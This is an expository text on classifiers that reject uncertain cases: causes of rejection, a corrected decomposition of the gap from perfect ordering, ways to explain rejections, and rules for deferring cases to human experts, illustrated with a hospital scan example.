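### Few rejections can mean overconfidence

A model may reject few cases because it is usually right or because its confidence is too high. Naive Bayes classifiers are often overconfident when their features carry overlapping information. Suppose one measurement favours class A by 3 to 1, which is a probability of 75%. If the data include a second copy of the measurement, naive Bayes counts it as new evidence and raises the odds to 9 to 1, or 90%. With five copies, the odds are 243 to 1 and the confidence is 99.6%, although the classifier is still wrong a quarter of the time.

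Neither rejection rule in the experiment would catch these errors. The probabilities are far from even, and the bootstrap copies agree because they all count the same evidence five times.

### More training data

Barandas and colleagues repeated the experiment with increasingly large training sets, starting at 300 points. As the sets grew, the models rejected fewer cases for disagreement between bootstrap copies, while rejections for ambiguity stayed roughly constant. The accuracy of Gaussian naive Bayes levelled off at about 1,000 training points, while KDE Bayes, whose copies disagreed more, kept improving.

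As the training set grew, KDE Bayes became more accurate without rejection, but its accuracy on the accepted cases hardly changed. The extra data mainly let it answer more cases at about the same accuracy. Selective risk alone would not show this benefit, so it is better to plot coverage as well, or the total loss from errors and rejections.

Barandas and colleagues reasonably infer that frequent disagreement among a model's copies is a sign that more data would help, but a lack of disagreement does not mean that the model is good. In their second artificial dataset, each feature's distribution had two peaks within a class, while Gaussian naive Bayes can fit only one. With about 100,000 training points, the model's copies almost never disagreed. Even after rejecting 10% of cases, the model was right on only 72% of the rest.

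Changing the model can reduce rejections for ambiguity even when the features stay the same. On the same dataset, Gaussian naive Bayes rejected many cases as ambiguous, but KDE Bayes, which can fit two peaks, rejected few of them as ambiguous. Rejections for ambiguity therefore don't always mean that better features are needed, although they are usually interpreted that way.

Suppose, for example, that class A has two equal peaks at −3 and 3, class B has one peak at 0, all the peaks have a standard deviation of 1, and the classes are equally common. At 0, the true probability of class B is about 99%. A single bell curve fitted to class A is centred at 0 with a standard deviation of about 3.2, so it covers class B, and the model gives class B a probability of only 76% at 0. With more data, the model would estimate the wrong curve more precisely, so the number of rejections for ambiguity would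 stay constant.

### Combining two models

Gaussian naive Bayes and KDE Bayes tended to reject cases for different reasons on this second dataset, so Barandas and colleagues combined them. If only one model accepts a case, the system uses that model's answer. If both accept it and agree, the system uses their shared answer. It rejects the case if both models reject it or if both accept it but disagree.

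They compared the systems at the same rejection rate of 10%, with about 90,000 training points.

| Measure | Gaussian naive Bayes | KDE Bayes | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on accepted cases | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Classification quality | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Rejection quality | 2.60 | 5.84 | 6.89 |

The combination is better on all three measures, but only slightly. Its accuracy is 0.86 instead of 0.85, which means about 9 fewer errors per 1,000 cases. Because both figures are rounded, the real difference could be from almost zero to about 18 errors. Barandas and colleagues call the results preliminary, and they did not test the obvious alternative of averaging the two models' probabilities, as an ordinary ensemble does.

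The rule is risky if one of the models is overconfident. A model that never rejects would answer every case the other model rejects, so the combination would reject a case only when the two models disagreed. A team can check for overconfidence by measuring the error rate on labelled cases that only one model accepts. If that error rate is above c, the system should reject those cases. Barandas and colleagues acknowledge that the rule does not extend easily to more than two models.

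### Recognising activities from a smartphone

The second test used 10,299 recordings from smartphone motion sensors, each labelled with one of six activities such as walking, sitting and lying down. Barandas and colleagues trained on 7,352 recordings from 70% of the volunteers and tested on recordings from the rest. They reduced the original 561 features to 17. The costs in the table are again calculated from the published figures, and rounding makes them uncertain by about 5 either way.

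| Model | Accuracy without rejection | Rejected | Accuracy on the rest | Total cost per 1,000 cases at c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.91 | 6% | 0.93 | 78 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 0.87 | 13% | 0.94 | 78 |
| Logistic regression | 0.89 | 6% | 0.92 | 87 |
| KDE Bayes | 0.88 | 12% | 0.92 | 94 |
| Gaussian naive Bayes | 0.89 | 3% | 0.90 | 103 |
| Decision tree | 0.82 | 23% | 0.92 | 108 |
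| Random forest | 0.84 | 16% | 0.91 | 108 |

They selected Gaussian naive Bayes for its low rejection rate and satisfactory accuracy. But the support vector machine classified 91% of all cases correctly without rejecting any, while Gaussian naive Bayes classified 90% of the remaining cases correctly even after rejecting the 3% with its least certain predictions. In 1,000 cases, that is about 910 correct answers from the support vector machine and 873 from Gaussian naive Bayes.

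Gaussian naive Bayes had the lowest rejection rate of the seven models and also the lowest accuracy on accepted cases. This pattern is consistent with overconfidence, which could arise because features from the same phone are likely to overlap. A plot of confidence against accuracy would show whether the model is overconfident.

The k-nearest-neighbours result shows how misleading accuracy without rejection can be. The model was four points less accurate than the support vector machine but matched it on total cost because its rejections removed more errors.

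Barandas and colleagues also combined KDE Bayes with logistic regression on these recordings. At equal rejection rates, the combination beat both models for almost every measure and training-set size. It also rejected fewer cases than either model did under its own thresholds. They did not compare the combination with the support vector machine, so it is unclear whether combining two weaker models was better than using the strongest one.

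### Why a classifier falls short of perfect ordering

Rejection rates depend on the chosen thresholds, so they are a poor guide to what is wrong with a model. Rabanser and Papernot examine the gap between a classifier's accuracy on accepted cases and the accuracy that perfect ordering would give at the same coverage. For the invented classifier at 70% coverage, perfect ordering would leave no errors among the accepted cases, so the gap equals the selective risk, 3.0 percentage points.

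They attribute the gap to five sources:

- label noise, when the features do not determine the label
- model limits, when a better classifier could answer correctly from the same features
- ranking error, when the score accepts riskier cases before safer ones
- sampling error, from measuring the gap on a limited number of cases
- optimisation error and shift, when training stops short of the best model or new data differ from the training data.

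The list is useful, but the published formula for model limits is wrong. For labels 0 and 1, the formula averages the absolute difference between the probability that the classifier's answer is right and the probability that the label is 1, over the accepted inputs. These two probabilities are equal when the classifier answers 1, so the formula then gives zero however bad the answer is.

The stated bound on the gap can fail. Suppose the probability of label 1 is 0.1 for every input, and the classifier always answers 1, so it is right 10% of the time. The model term is 0, the ranking term is 0 because all the inputs are equally risky, and the noise term is 0.1, so the bound is 0.1. At 10% coverage, perfect ordering would accept only the correct answers and have an accuracy of 100%. The actual accuracy is 10%, so the gap is 0.9. The gap exceeds the bound at every coverage below 50%.

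A classifier that always answers 0 is the best possible one for this problem, but the formula gives it a model term of 0.8. Rabanser's doctoral thesis, which includes this work, has the same definition.

The bound can be repaired. For each input, let q be the probability that the classifier's answer is right and q* the probability that the best possible answer is right. At a given coverage, the ideal accepted set contains the inputs with the highest q. Then

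selective risk = average of (1 − q*) over the ideal set + average of (q* − q) over the ideal set + (average q over the ideal set − average q over the actual accepted set).

The three terms measure label noise, model limits and ranking error. The equation is exact because the intermediate terms cancel, leaving one minus the average q over the actual accepted set. A perfect ordering produces no errors until coverage reaches the classifier's full-coverage accuracy, so up to that point the three terms add up to the gap. At higher coverage they add up to more than the gap, so their sum is still an upper bound. In the example where the classifier always answers 1, the terms are 0.1, 0.8 and 0, which gives the correct gap of 0.9 at 10% coverage.

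Suppose we knew q and q* for the 1,000 cases in the running example, where the classifier accepts 700 cases and makes 21 errors on them. If it would have made 12 errors on the safest 700 cases, ranking error accounts for the other 9, or 1.3 percentage points of the gap. If the best possible classifier would still have made 5 errors on those safest cases, noise accounts for 0.7 points and model limits for the remaining 1.0.

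In practice nobody knows these probabilities, so a team can only estimate the terms. *Structure-Aware Graph Abstention for Reliable Selective Forecasting* (2026) proves that the loss from poor ranking is at most the share of accepted cases outside the ideal set, multiplied by the largest possible error. If each error counts as 1 and 35 of the 700 accepted cases are outside the ideal set, this loss is at most 5 points. Rabanser and Papernot give a similar bound but measure the misplaced cases as a share of all cases instead of accepted ones, so their bound can fail when coverage is below 50%.

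If the team measures the other terms on new data, shift appears in them as more noise, a worse model or a worse ranking, so it does not need a separate term. Optimisation error does not need one either, because it is part of the difference between the actual classifier and the best possible one.

### Experiments on each source

The mistake in the formula does not affect the experiments, which measure the gap directly. Rabanser and Papernot mostly report the area of the gap over all coverages, which is the E-AURC.

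The first experiments compared models of different sizes. On an artificial dataset of two interlocking half-moons, a small neural network came closer to perfect ordering than logistic regression, which can draw only a straight boundary. On CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 had a much smaller gap from perfect ordering than the small network, but the larger WideResNet-50 was hardly better than ResNet-18.

They also compared two versions of Gemma 3, an open language model from Google, with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters. They tested both on ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and MMLU (exam questions from many subjects). The last column compares each E-AURC with the value that random confidence scores would give at the same accuracy.

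| Test | Model | Accuracy | E-AURC | Share of the E-AURC for random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 billion | 56.2% | 0.114 | 35% |
| ARC-Challenge | 12 billion | 68.9% | 0.091 | 35% |
| MMLU | 4 billion | 59.6% | 0.107 | 35% |
| MMLU | 12 billion | 74.5% | 0.082 | 37% |

The larger model has a smaller gap on both tests, but it does no better relative to random scores. Its higher accuracy could therefore explain the whole improvement, so a team that needs better ranking can't assume that a larger model will provide it.

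Rabanser and Papernot studied label noise by increasing the overlap between the half-moons in four steps. At each step, accuracy fell further below the accuracy of a perfect ordering. They found the same pattern with CIFAR images on which human labellers disagreed. For the smaller Gemma model on MMLU, the E-AURC was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of questions and 0.316 on the noisiest quarter.

The half-moons data provide the clearest evidence because the researchers controlled the noise. They sorted the MMLU questions by how well humans and language models agreed, which may reflect difficulty as much as label noise. Random scores can give an E-AURC of at most about 0.37, so the 0.316 on the noisiest quarter also means that the model's confidence was of little use there. Either the confidence score ranked the questions badly, or the questions were all about equally likely to produce an error.

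To study distribution shift, Rabanser and Papernot used CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of damage, including blur, fog and heavy compression. The E-AURC rose from 0.004 on clean images to 0.106 at the most severe of five damage levels. The increase reflects both lower accuracy and worse ranking.

In their earlier comparison of confidence scores, an ensemble reduced the gap, while temperature scaling barely changed it. They also tested whether a model contains information about its own errors that its confidence score doesn't reflect. They trained a small network to predict errors from the internal features of a ResNet-18, using images held back from the main training, and measured how much better this network predicted errors than the classifier's own confidence did.

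On CIFAR-100, the small network's advantage grew during training for an ordinary classifier, with or without temperature scaling, but stayed roughly constant for an ensemble. On Stanford Cars, the advantage was small only for the ensemble. Rabanser and Papernot treat a large advantage as a sign of poor ranking, but the test compares squared errors, so better calibration can also produce an advantage. The published curves show only how the advantage changed after the first pass through the training data, not its size. Comparing selective risk at the planned coverage is a more direct test.

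### From rejected cases to a remedy

These results suggest a way to diagnose a classifier. A team can take random samples of rejected and accepted cases and ask several qualified people to label them independently. The accepted cases are necessary because an overconfident classifier accepts its worst mistakes.

| Pattern | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| People agree with each other but not with the recorded label | Wrong labels | Relabel |
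| People disagree when they see only what the classifier sees, but agree when they see more | Missing information | Better features |
| Bootstrap copies disagree, and total cost is still falling as training data grow | Too little data | More data |
| People and the recorded label agree, copies make the same mistake, and more data does not help | Model limits | A larger or different model |
| Another score leaves fewer errors on the same classifier at the same coverage | Ranking error | The new score |
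| Rejections or errors are concentrated in one site, device or period | Shift | Training data from that source |

The team should check the labels first, because wrong labels distort every other check. Suppose reviewers find that 6 of the 21 accepted errors in the running example were correct predictions with wrong labels. Correcting those labels lowers the measured selective risk to 15/700, or 2.1%. But some of the 679 apparently correct answers may also have wrong labels, and correcting only the errors can never raise the measured risk. The team should therefore relabel a random sample of the apparently correct answers too.

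The next step is to try a more flexible model on the same features. This usually takes fewer resources than adding a new measurement, and the two-peak data show that we cannot tell from a model's own estimate of ambiguity whether information is missing or the model fits badly. If a much better model rejects the same cases, and people also disagree about them, better features are more likely to help. If neither people nor any model can separate the classes, the system must keep abstaining on those cases.

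The team can estimate whether more data would help by training on a quarter, half and all of its existing data. Suppose the total cost at c = 0.2 is 110, then 93, then 81 per 1,000 cases. The two doublings saved 17 and 12, so another might save about 8. At £50 per error, that is £400 per 1,000 cases, and new labels costing £20,000 would pay for themselves after about 50,000 cases. This extrapolation is rough, but it is better evidence than the disagreement between bootstrap copies alone.

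People have already labelled the rejected cases, and adding them to the training set can teach the classifier about its weak regions. But adding only these cases makes difficult cases look more common than they are, which distorts the classifier's probabilities. To reduce the distortion, the team can give the rejected cases less weight or add a random sample of accepted ones. It should still test the retrained classifier on cases drawn in their natural proportions.

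Some remedies affect more than one source of the gap. Rabanser and Papernot note that a better estimate of the class probabilities can reduce both model limits and ranking error. They also warn that strong data augmentation (training on heavily altered copies of the inputs) can harm selective classification for some minority classes. So it is best to make one change at a time and compare the old and new systems on the same held-out cases.

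### Resetting the threshold after retraining

A threshold is specific to one trained model. Retraining changes the confidence scores, even if the architecture stays the same, so a threshold of 0.80 may then accept a different share of cases, with a different error rate.

Suppose the hospital retrains the invented classifier on more data and tests it on 1,000 cases at two thresholds.

| System | Accepted | Errors | Selective risk | Total cost at c = 0.2 |
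|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, threshold 0.80 | 700 | 21 | 3.0% | 81 |
| New model, threshold 0.80 | 850 | 51 | 6.0% | 81 |
| New model, threshold 0.90 | 760 | 19 | 2.5% | 67 |

If the hospital kept the old threshold, it would conclude that retraining had saved nothing, and the system would exceed its 5% target. With a new threshold, the new model answers more cases than the old one and makes fewer errors.

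A density threshold can change too. Barandas and colleagues set theirs at a percentile of the training scores, so it changes with the training data.

If the target is a fixed coverage, the team can reset the threshold without new labels by scoring recent cases and choosing the value that accepts the required share of them. The actual coverage will still vary. With a target of 70% and 1,000 recent cases, its standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/1,000), or about 1.4 percentage points, so an office with a strict limit on reviews should aim for slightly higher coverage than the limit requires.

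If the target is a maximum selective risk, the team has to repeat the calibration procedure with the new model frozen. It can reuse the old calibration set only if those cases still resemble current ones and it has not used them to train or choose the new model. If the team tests several models on the same set, each combination of model and threshold counts as a candidate. Ten models with five thresholds each make 50 candidates, enough to raise the corrected bound in the running example above the 5% target. The simplest solution is to choose the model on development data and keep the calibration set for the model the hospital intends to use.

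## Explaining why a case was rejected

Different questions about the hospital's classifier need different explanations. When it rejects a scan, a doctor may ask why, and what would have led it to make a prediction. When it does make a prediction, the doctor needs to know how much to trust it.

The simplest way to explain a rejection is to report that the confidence, for example 0.65, was below the threshold of 0.80. This is accurate, but a doctor can't learn from it which features kept the confidence low or whether another test would help.

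### Charts of rejections by source

Barandas and colleagues explain a rejection by showing which of their three thresholds the case exceeded: ambiguity, disagreement between bootstrap copies of the model, or unfamiliarity. Their chart for a whole dataset shows the share of cases rejected as one bar. Three bars aligned beneath it mark which rejected cases exceeded each threshold, so overlaps are easy to see. On one artificial dataset, every case that exceeded the disagreement threshold also exceeded the ambiguity threshold. A second set of charts gives the same breakdown for each class.

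The chart for a single case has one bar per source, with zero at the rejection threshold. A bar extends to one side if the score is on the acceptance side of the threshold and to the other if it is on the rejection side, and a full-length bar represents the largest possible value. In one example with six classes, 40% of the 20 bootstrap copies did not predict the most common label. The largest possible share is 80%, so the bar was half its full length.

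The bar for each source has its own scale, so a longer bar for disagreement than for ambiguity does not mean that disagreement is the greater risk. The disagreement threshold is zero, so no case can pass it narrowly. If all 20 copies agree, the bar has its full length on the confident side. If one copy changes its label, the bar switches to the uncertain side, with about 6% of its full length.

On the smartphone recordings, the classifier rejected about 100 of the 2,947 test cases. Ambiguity appeared only among walking, walking upstairs and walking downstairs, which Barandas and colleagues attribute to their similarity. Lying down had no rejections for ambiguity or disagreement, but the most for unfamiliarity. A developer might add a sensor that measures changes in height and collect more varied recordings of people lying down.

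However, the ambiguity result may be partly due to the threshold. With the rejection cost that Barandas and colleagues chose, the rule can reject a recording for ambiguity only when at least three classes are plausible, if the probabilities are right. It could therefore catch a three-way confusion between kinds of walking, but not a two-way confusion between sitting and standing. The walking classes also had only about 30 rejected recordings in total.

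### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to a case that would have led the system to accept it. *Explaining Reject Options of Learning Vector Quantization Classifiers* (Artelt, Brinkrolf and colleagues, 2022) measures the size of a change by summing the changes to all the features, which favours explanations that alter only a few features.

Suppose a classifier uses three measurements of a lump, each scaled from 0 to 1, and calculates

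s = 4 × size + 2 × irregularity + brightness − 3.

A positive s means "tumour" and a negative s means "no tumour". The confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−|s|)), so a threshold of 0.80 rejects every case with s between about −1.39 and 1.39. A lump with a size of 0.5, an irregularity of 0.6 and a brightness of 0.4 has an s of 0.6 and a confidence of 0.65, so the classifier rejects it. The smallest change that would lead to acceptance is raising the size from 0.50 to 0.70. If only the irregularity changed, it would have to rise to 0.99, and no change in brightness alone would be enough.

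If the measurement of size could easily be off by 0.2, the doctor has a reason to repeat it. The explanation is not advice to the patient, and the classifier could still be wrong about a lump of size 0.70.

Counterfactuals can also separate sources of uncertainty that a single score combines. Artelt and colleagues used classifiers that represent each class by typical points, called prototypes, and give an input the label of the nearest one. One of their confidence scores is

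(d₂ − d₁)/(d₂ + d₁),

where d₁ is the squared distance to the nearest prototype and d₂ is the squared distance to the nearest prototype of another class. Suppose there is one measurement, with prototypes at 0 and 4. An input at 1.8 lies almost midway between them and an input at 22 lies far beyond both, but both have a score of 0.20. With a threshold of 0.5, the nearest accepted values are about 1.5 and 9.5. The first change moves the input away from the other class, so the input was ambiguous. The second moves it towards the prototypes, so the input was unfamiliar.

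Artelt and colleagues tested their method by adding random noise to 30% of the features in four datasets, one on wine and three medical. For cases that the classifier rejected only because of the noise, they counted how many noisy features the counterfactual altered. With the score above, it altered 96% to 100% of them. It probably did not achieve this just by altering every feature, because on cases without added noise it altered only 24% to 44% of all features. With a score based on distance from the decision boundary, it altered 45% to 72% of the noisy features. A baseline that used the nearest accepted training case altered all the noisy features, but on three of the four datasets it altered every other feature too.

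### Semifactuals

A semifactual is a change that would still leave the case rejected. Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Even if*, look for a large change to few features that keeps the confidence below the threshold without lowering it. For the lump, one semifactual is raising the brightness from 0.4 to 1.0. This increases s to 1.2 and the confidence to 0.77, which is still below the threshold.

Artelt and Hammer produce several semifactuals for each case, using different features where possible. A second semifactual for the lump is "even if the irregularity had been 0.9", which also gives a confidence of 0.77. A doctor who reads both might conclude that neither measurement matters. But with both changes, s would be 1.8 and the confidence 0.86, so the classifier would accept the case.

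In tests on the same four datasets with three kinds of classifier, the method usually found valid semifactuals, but with Gaussian naive Bayes it succeeded only 40% of the time on one medical dataset and 49% on another. The semifactuals seldom altered the noisy features. Artelt and Hammer consider this a strength, since a semifactual should point to features that did not cause the rejection. The evidence is weak, because an explanation that typically alters one feature cannot include many noisy ones. They also warn that someone could use semifactuals to persuade a person that nothing would have changed the decision.

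### A simple local model of the rejector

*Model Agnostic Local Explanations of Reject* (Artelt, Visser and Hammer, 2022) presents a method that needs only the system's decisions, so it can be used when a system is too complicated to analyse directly or its supplier doesn't disclose how it works. The method creates many variations of the rejected case, records whether the system rejects each one, and fits a small decision tree to the results. The explanation is either the list of features the tree relies on or a counterfactual calculated from the tree.

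Suppose we vary each measurement of the lump at random by up to 0.3 in either direction. The classifier rejects about 82% of the variations. A tree with the single rule "reject if the size is below 0.70" matches the classifier's decision on about 88% of them. This rule is easy to understand, but it is only six percentage points better than assuming that the classifier always rejects, and it omits irregularity and brightness.

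The published tests showed similar omissions. After the same kind of noise, the trees' feature lists included 18% to 58% of the noisy features, and the counterfactuals included 4% to 50%. The tree sometimes failed on the case it was supposed to explain. For a nearest-neighbour classifier on liver fibrosis data, the tree reproduced the system's rejection of the original case only 31% of the time. A team can catch some of these failures without labels by checking whether the real system accepts each proposed counterfactual.

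All three papers say it is unclear whether their explanations are useful to people, and call for user studies. Checking whether an explanation recovers noisy features tests whether it finds a known cause, but not whether a doctor who reads it makes a better decision.

### Explanations with a guarantee

*Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (Fernandes and Rocha, 2026) avoids the errors of a local model by considering only linear classifiers. The method finds the smallest set of feature values that guarantees rejection, whatever values the other features take within their permitted ranges. For the lump, no single measurement guarantees rejection, but a size of 0.5 and an irregularity of 0.6 together do, because s then stays between 0.2 and 1.2 for every possible brightness.

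Rejections tend to need longer explanations than accepted predictions. The average was longer on seven of the ten datasets that Fernandes and Rocha tested. They suggest this is because the explanation of a rejection has to keep the score between two limits, while that of an accepted prediction only has to keep it beyond one. For a classifier that tells handwritten threes from eights, the explanation of a rejection fixed an average of 533 of the 784 pixels, too many for a reader to use, compared with 253 for an accepted prediction. However, the test included only three rejected digits.

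The guarantee makes the explanations longer because it covers every combination of values, including ones that never occur in practice. Anchors, an older method based on sampling, gives much shorter explanations but no guarantee. Its explanations for the three rejected digits were empty.

### Rejectors built from readable rules

A developer can build a rejector from rules that people can read, rather than explaining it afterwards. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana et al., 2025) does this for predictions that may be unfair. Its system, IFAC, first looks for groups that the classifier seems to treat worse than otherwise similar people. If a person belongs to such a group, IFAC finds the ten most similar people in a reference group, such as white men, and the ten most similar people outside the reference group. It treats the prediction as unfair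 if the shares with a good outcome differ by more than 30 percentage points between these two sets.

Lenders and colleagues describe two black women in their thirties who worked in management. The classifier predicted a low income for both, and IFAC rejected both predictions under the same rule. IFAC's explanation is useful here because it gives the reviewer facts to check. In both cases, most of the similar white men had high incomes. Many of the men compared with the first woman had more education and worked longer hours, so a reviewer might keep the prediction. A reviewer might overrule the second prediction, because the men matched that woman in education and hours.

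With a random forest answering 80% of cases in the income data, IFAC was 80% accurate, compared with 83% for a plain confidence threshold. But the share of high earners wrongly predicted to have low incomes differed between groups by 20 points with IFAC and 40 with the threshold. IFAC gives these explanations only when it rejects a prediction as unfair, because it uses an ordinary threshold to reject uncertain ones. It can also reverse a prediction that seems both unfair and uncertain, so an accepted answer may differ from the classifier's prediction. Lenders and colleagues leave user studies for later work.

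*L2loRe* (Punzi, Pellungrini and Giannotti, 2025) uses the distance from a case to its counterfactuals as the confidence score, so the same calculation determines whether the case is rejected and explains why. Lowering the lump's size from 0.50 to 0.35 would bring s to zero, where the label changes, so the distance is 0.15. Like other scores based on the decision boundary, this one can fail to flag unfamiliar inputs.

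### What an accepted prediction means

The overall error rate among the hospital's 700 accepted cases is 3%, but the rate is 1% in band A and 8% in band B. A doctor who applies the 3% figure to every answer will therefore trust answers in band A too little and those in band B far too much.

It is therefore better to report the error rate for cases with similar confidence. This rate is still an average, so it can differ from the error rate at a particular confidence. If the classifier is calibrated, an answer with a confidence of 0.80 is wrong about 20% of the time. The rate is also uncertain when it is estimated from few cases. Band B had 16 errors in 200 cases, or 8%, with a 95% interval of about 5% to 13%.

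Error rates can also differ between labels. Suppose 100 of the 700 answers are "tumour" and 15 of those are wrong, while the other 600 are "no tumour" and 6 are wrong. The error rate is then 15% for "tumour" answers and 1% for "no tumour" answers.

A classifier can accept a case without having good reasons for its answer. In *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025) point out that a model can be confident and correct while relying on the wrong features. Their system, REX, withholds a prediction when the explanation for it seems poor. It learns from examples of good and poor explanations, using the importance given to each feature, how well the explanation reflects what the model used (faithfulness), and how far repeated explanations agree (stability).

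The table gives the AUROC for separating good explanations from poor ones on three of the five benchmark datasets.

| Dataset | REX | Classifier's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer surgery | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Sleep recordings | 0.77 | 0.24 |
| Income | 0.94 | 0.58 |

On the sleep recordings, confidence did much worse than chance, so the most confident predictions tended to have the worst explanations. These tests favour REX, because the researchers simulated the quality labels and based them partly on faithfulness and stability, which REX receives as inputs. But Stradiotti and colleagues also collected 1,050 explanations with five human ratings each, and report that REX beat ordinary rejection methods on those too.

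A classifier that rejects predictions with poor explanations can abstain on cases it would have classified correctly. Rejecting predictions for this reason makes most sense where the user needs an explanation as well as the answer, for example because the law requires one.

### Whether rejection makes a model more interpretable

Barandas and colleagues conclude that measuring uncertainty can make a model more interpretable, because the source of a rejection suggests what went wrong. This is true in a limited sense. Rejections mark the cases where the model is unreliable by its own estimate, and a developer can learn from seeing them concentrated in one class. But they do not explain how the model chooses a label, and the decision to reject also needs explaining. Barandas and colleagues did not test whether their charts help users.

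A source label is also unreliable if the method behind it separates the sources poorly, as many methods do. On the artificial data, every rejection for disagreement was also a rejection for ambiguity, so a developer could not tell from the chart whether to collect more data or better features.

*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) presents CREDENCE, a system that aims to make the labels more reliable and more specific. It first estimates readable concepts, such as whether a restaurant review praises the service, and then predicts the overall rating from them. For each concept, it measures epistemic uncertainty by the disagreement between several predictors. A separate output, trained on cases where human annotators disagreed, estimates ambiguity. Someone checking the case can then see, for example,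 that the review clearly praises the food but is ambiguous about the service.

With a small language model on restaurant reviews, the ambiguity estimate had a correlation of 0.74 with annotators' uncertainty, but on a dataset of emotions the correlation was only 0.18. The epistemic estimate correlated only weakly with errors on both datasets (0.25 and 0.09). Mukherjee and colleagues argue that the two estimates cannot become the same because they come from different parts of the network, but separate parts can still learn to respond to the same difficult inputs. The method also needs several annotations per case to learn to estimate ambiguity.

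For the hospital, a short factual notice is safer than a confident claim about why the classifier rejected the case. For the rejected lump, the notice could give the confidence of 0.65, the threshold of 0.80 and the 36% error rate on past cases in band D. It could add that the classifier would have answered if the size had been 0.70, so that the doctor can consider measuring again. The notice should call the case "ambiguous" or "unfamiliar" only if the hospital has checked, on a sample of rejected cases, that those labels lead to the right follow-up.

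## Passing rejected cases to people

So far, an abstention has had a fixed penalty, whatever happens to the case afterwards. Usually a person then has to decide the case, and people make mistakes too.

### Counting everybody's errors

The hospital's classifier accepts 700 of 1,000 cases and makes 21 errors on them. If doctors read the 300 rejected cases and get 15% of them wrong, they add 45 errors, so the hospital makes 66 in all, compared with 114 if the classifier answered every case. The classifier would get 93 of the rejected cases (31%) wrong, so passing them to doctors reduces errors as long as the doctors get fewer than 31% wrong.

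The hospital has to measure the doctors' error rate on rejected cases, because the cases that a classifier rejects are often hard for people too. Doctors who get 5% of all cases wrong may therefore make more than 15 errors on the rejected ones. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which participants judged whether photographs from automatic wildlife cameras showed an animal. They were right on about 60% of the images that a model had passed on, whereas individual volunteers had earlier been right on about 96% of images in general. Difficulty may not explain the whole gap, because the participants and the volunteers were different people and the researchers chose the experiment's images so that the model was wrong on half of them.

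Rejected cases can also take longer to read. If a doctor needs six minutes for a rejected case and two minutes for any other, a classifier that handles 70% of the cases saves only 44% of the reading time.

### The deferral rule

*Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) splits the cost of passing a case to an expert into the expert's error and a fixed cost of asking. If doctors are wrong 15% of the time and asking one costs 0.05 (£2.50 when an error costs £50), these add up to 0.2, the rejection cost in the running example. The total cost of 81 then comes from 66 errors and 300 requests at 0.05 each.

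A fixed rejection cost assumes that the doctors are equally accurate on every case. To drop that assumption, let p be the probability that the classifier's answer is right, h the probability that the doctor's answer would be right, and k the cost of asking. Using the classifier's answer has an expected cost of 1 − p, and passing the case on has an expected cost of 1 − h + k. Passing it on is therefore cheaper when

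h − k > p.

The table applies this rule to three invented scans, with k at 0.05.

| Scan | Classifier right (p) | Doctor right (h) | h − k | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint mark, with earlier scans on file | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.90 | Doctor |
| Blurred image | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.67 | Classifier |
| Scar from an operation described in the notes | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.92 | Doctor |

The classifier is equally confident about the faint mark and the blurred image, but only the faint mark is worth a doctor's time. A confidence threshold of 0.80 would pass on both and keep the scar, for an expected cost of 0.58 over the three scans. The deferral rule passes on the faint mark and the scar, for an expected cost of 0.48. (A new scan might be better than either answer for the blurred image.)

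The same problem can affect a whole band. Suppose the doctors' 45 errors consist of 6 in band C, 15 in band D and 24 in band E. In band E they are wrong 48% of the time, as often as the classifier, so they avoid no errors by reading those 50 cases. If they read 50 cases from band B instead, and were wrong on 2% of them compared with the classifier's 8%, they would avoid three errors. Rejecting the least certain cases first is the best use of the doctors' time only if their advantage over the classifier is greatest on those cases.

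People and models can also be good at different things. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* reports that radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, while the model was better at diagnosing early liver fibrosis.

When staff time is limited, the hospital should give staff the cases with the largest difference between h and p until their time runs out. Ruggieri and Pugnana cite a proof that a threshold on this kind of score is optimal.

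### Learning the rule from past decisions

Nobody knows h for a new case, so the system has to estimate it from records of what people decided. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a network on records that each contain an input, its true label and the expert's decision. The network has one output for each class and an extra one for deferring, and all the outputs add up to 1. The loss for each record is

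−ln(p_true) − e × ln(p_defer),

where p_true is the output for the true class, p_defer is the output for deferring, and e is 1 if the expert was right and 0 if not. If the expert was wrong, the loss falls only when the output for the true class rises. If the expert was right, raising either output lowers it.

With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, minimising this loss gives the deferral rule with k = 0. For the faint mark in the table, the best outputs are 0.36 for the more likely label, 0.15 for the other label and 0.49 for deferring, so the system passes the case to the doctor. If the doctor were right only 60% of the time, the more likely label would get 0.44 and deferring 0.38, so the system would answer. A more general version of the loss can include a penalty for asking the doctor.

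A simpler method trains two separate models, an ordinary classifier and a model that predicts whether the expert will be right, and gives each case to the classifier or the expert, whichever has the higher estimated probability of being right. Mozannar and Sontag argue that joint training is better when data are scarce or the classifier is too simple for the whole task, because the classifier can then concentrate on cases the expert gets wrong. They tested this on CIFAR-10 with a simulated expert who knew five of the ten classes and guessed on the rest. With 2,000 training images, the jointly trained system was right on 70.1% of images and the two-model system on 62.3%. With the full training set, the jointly trained system's advantage, averaged across experts of differing ability, was only about one percentage point.

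Records of human decisions can be expensive to collect. In another test, Mozannar and Sontag had human labels for only 5,000 of 55,000 images, so they trained a model to predict the human errors on the rest. The joint system was right on 96.3% of test images, compared with 95.1% for the two-model system. But it passed 48% of the images to the simulated annotator, while the two-model system passed about 21%, so part of the gain may come from using more human work. The annotator alone was right about 95.2% of the time, so the two-model system saved most of the work without improving accuracy.

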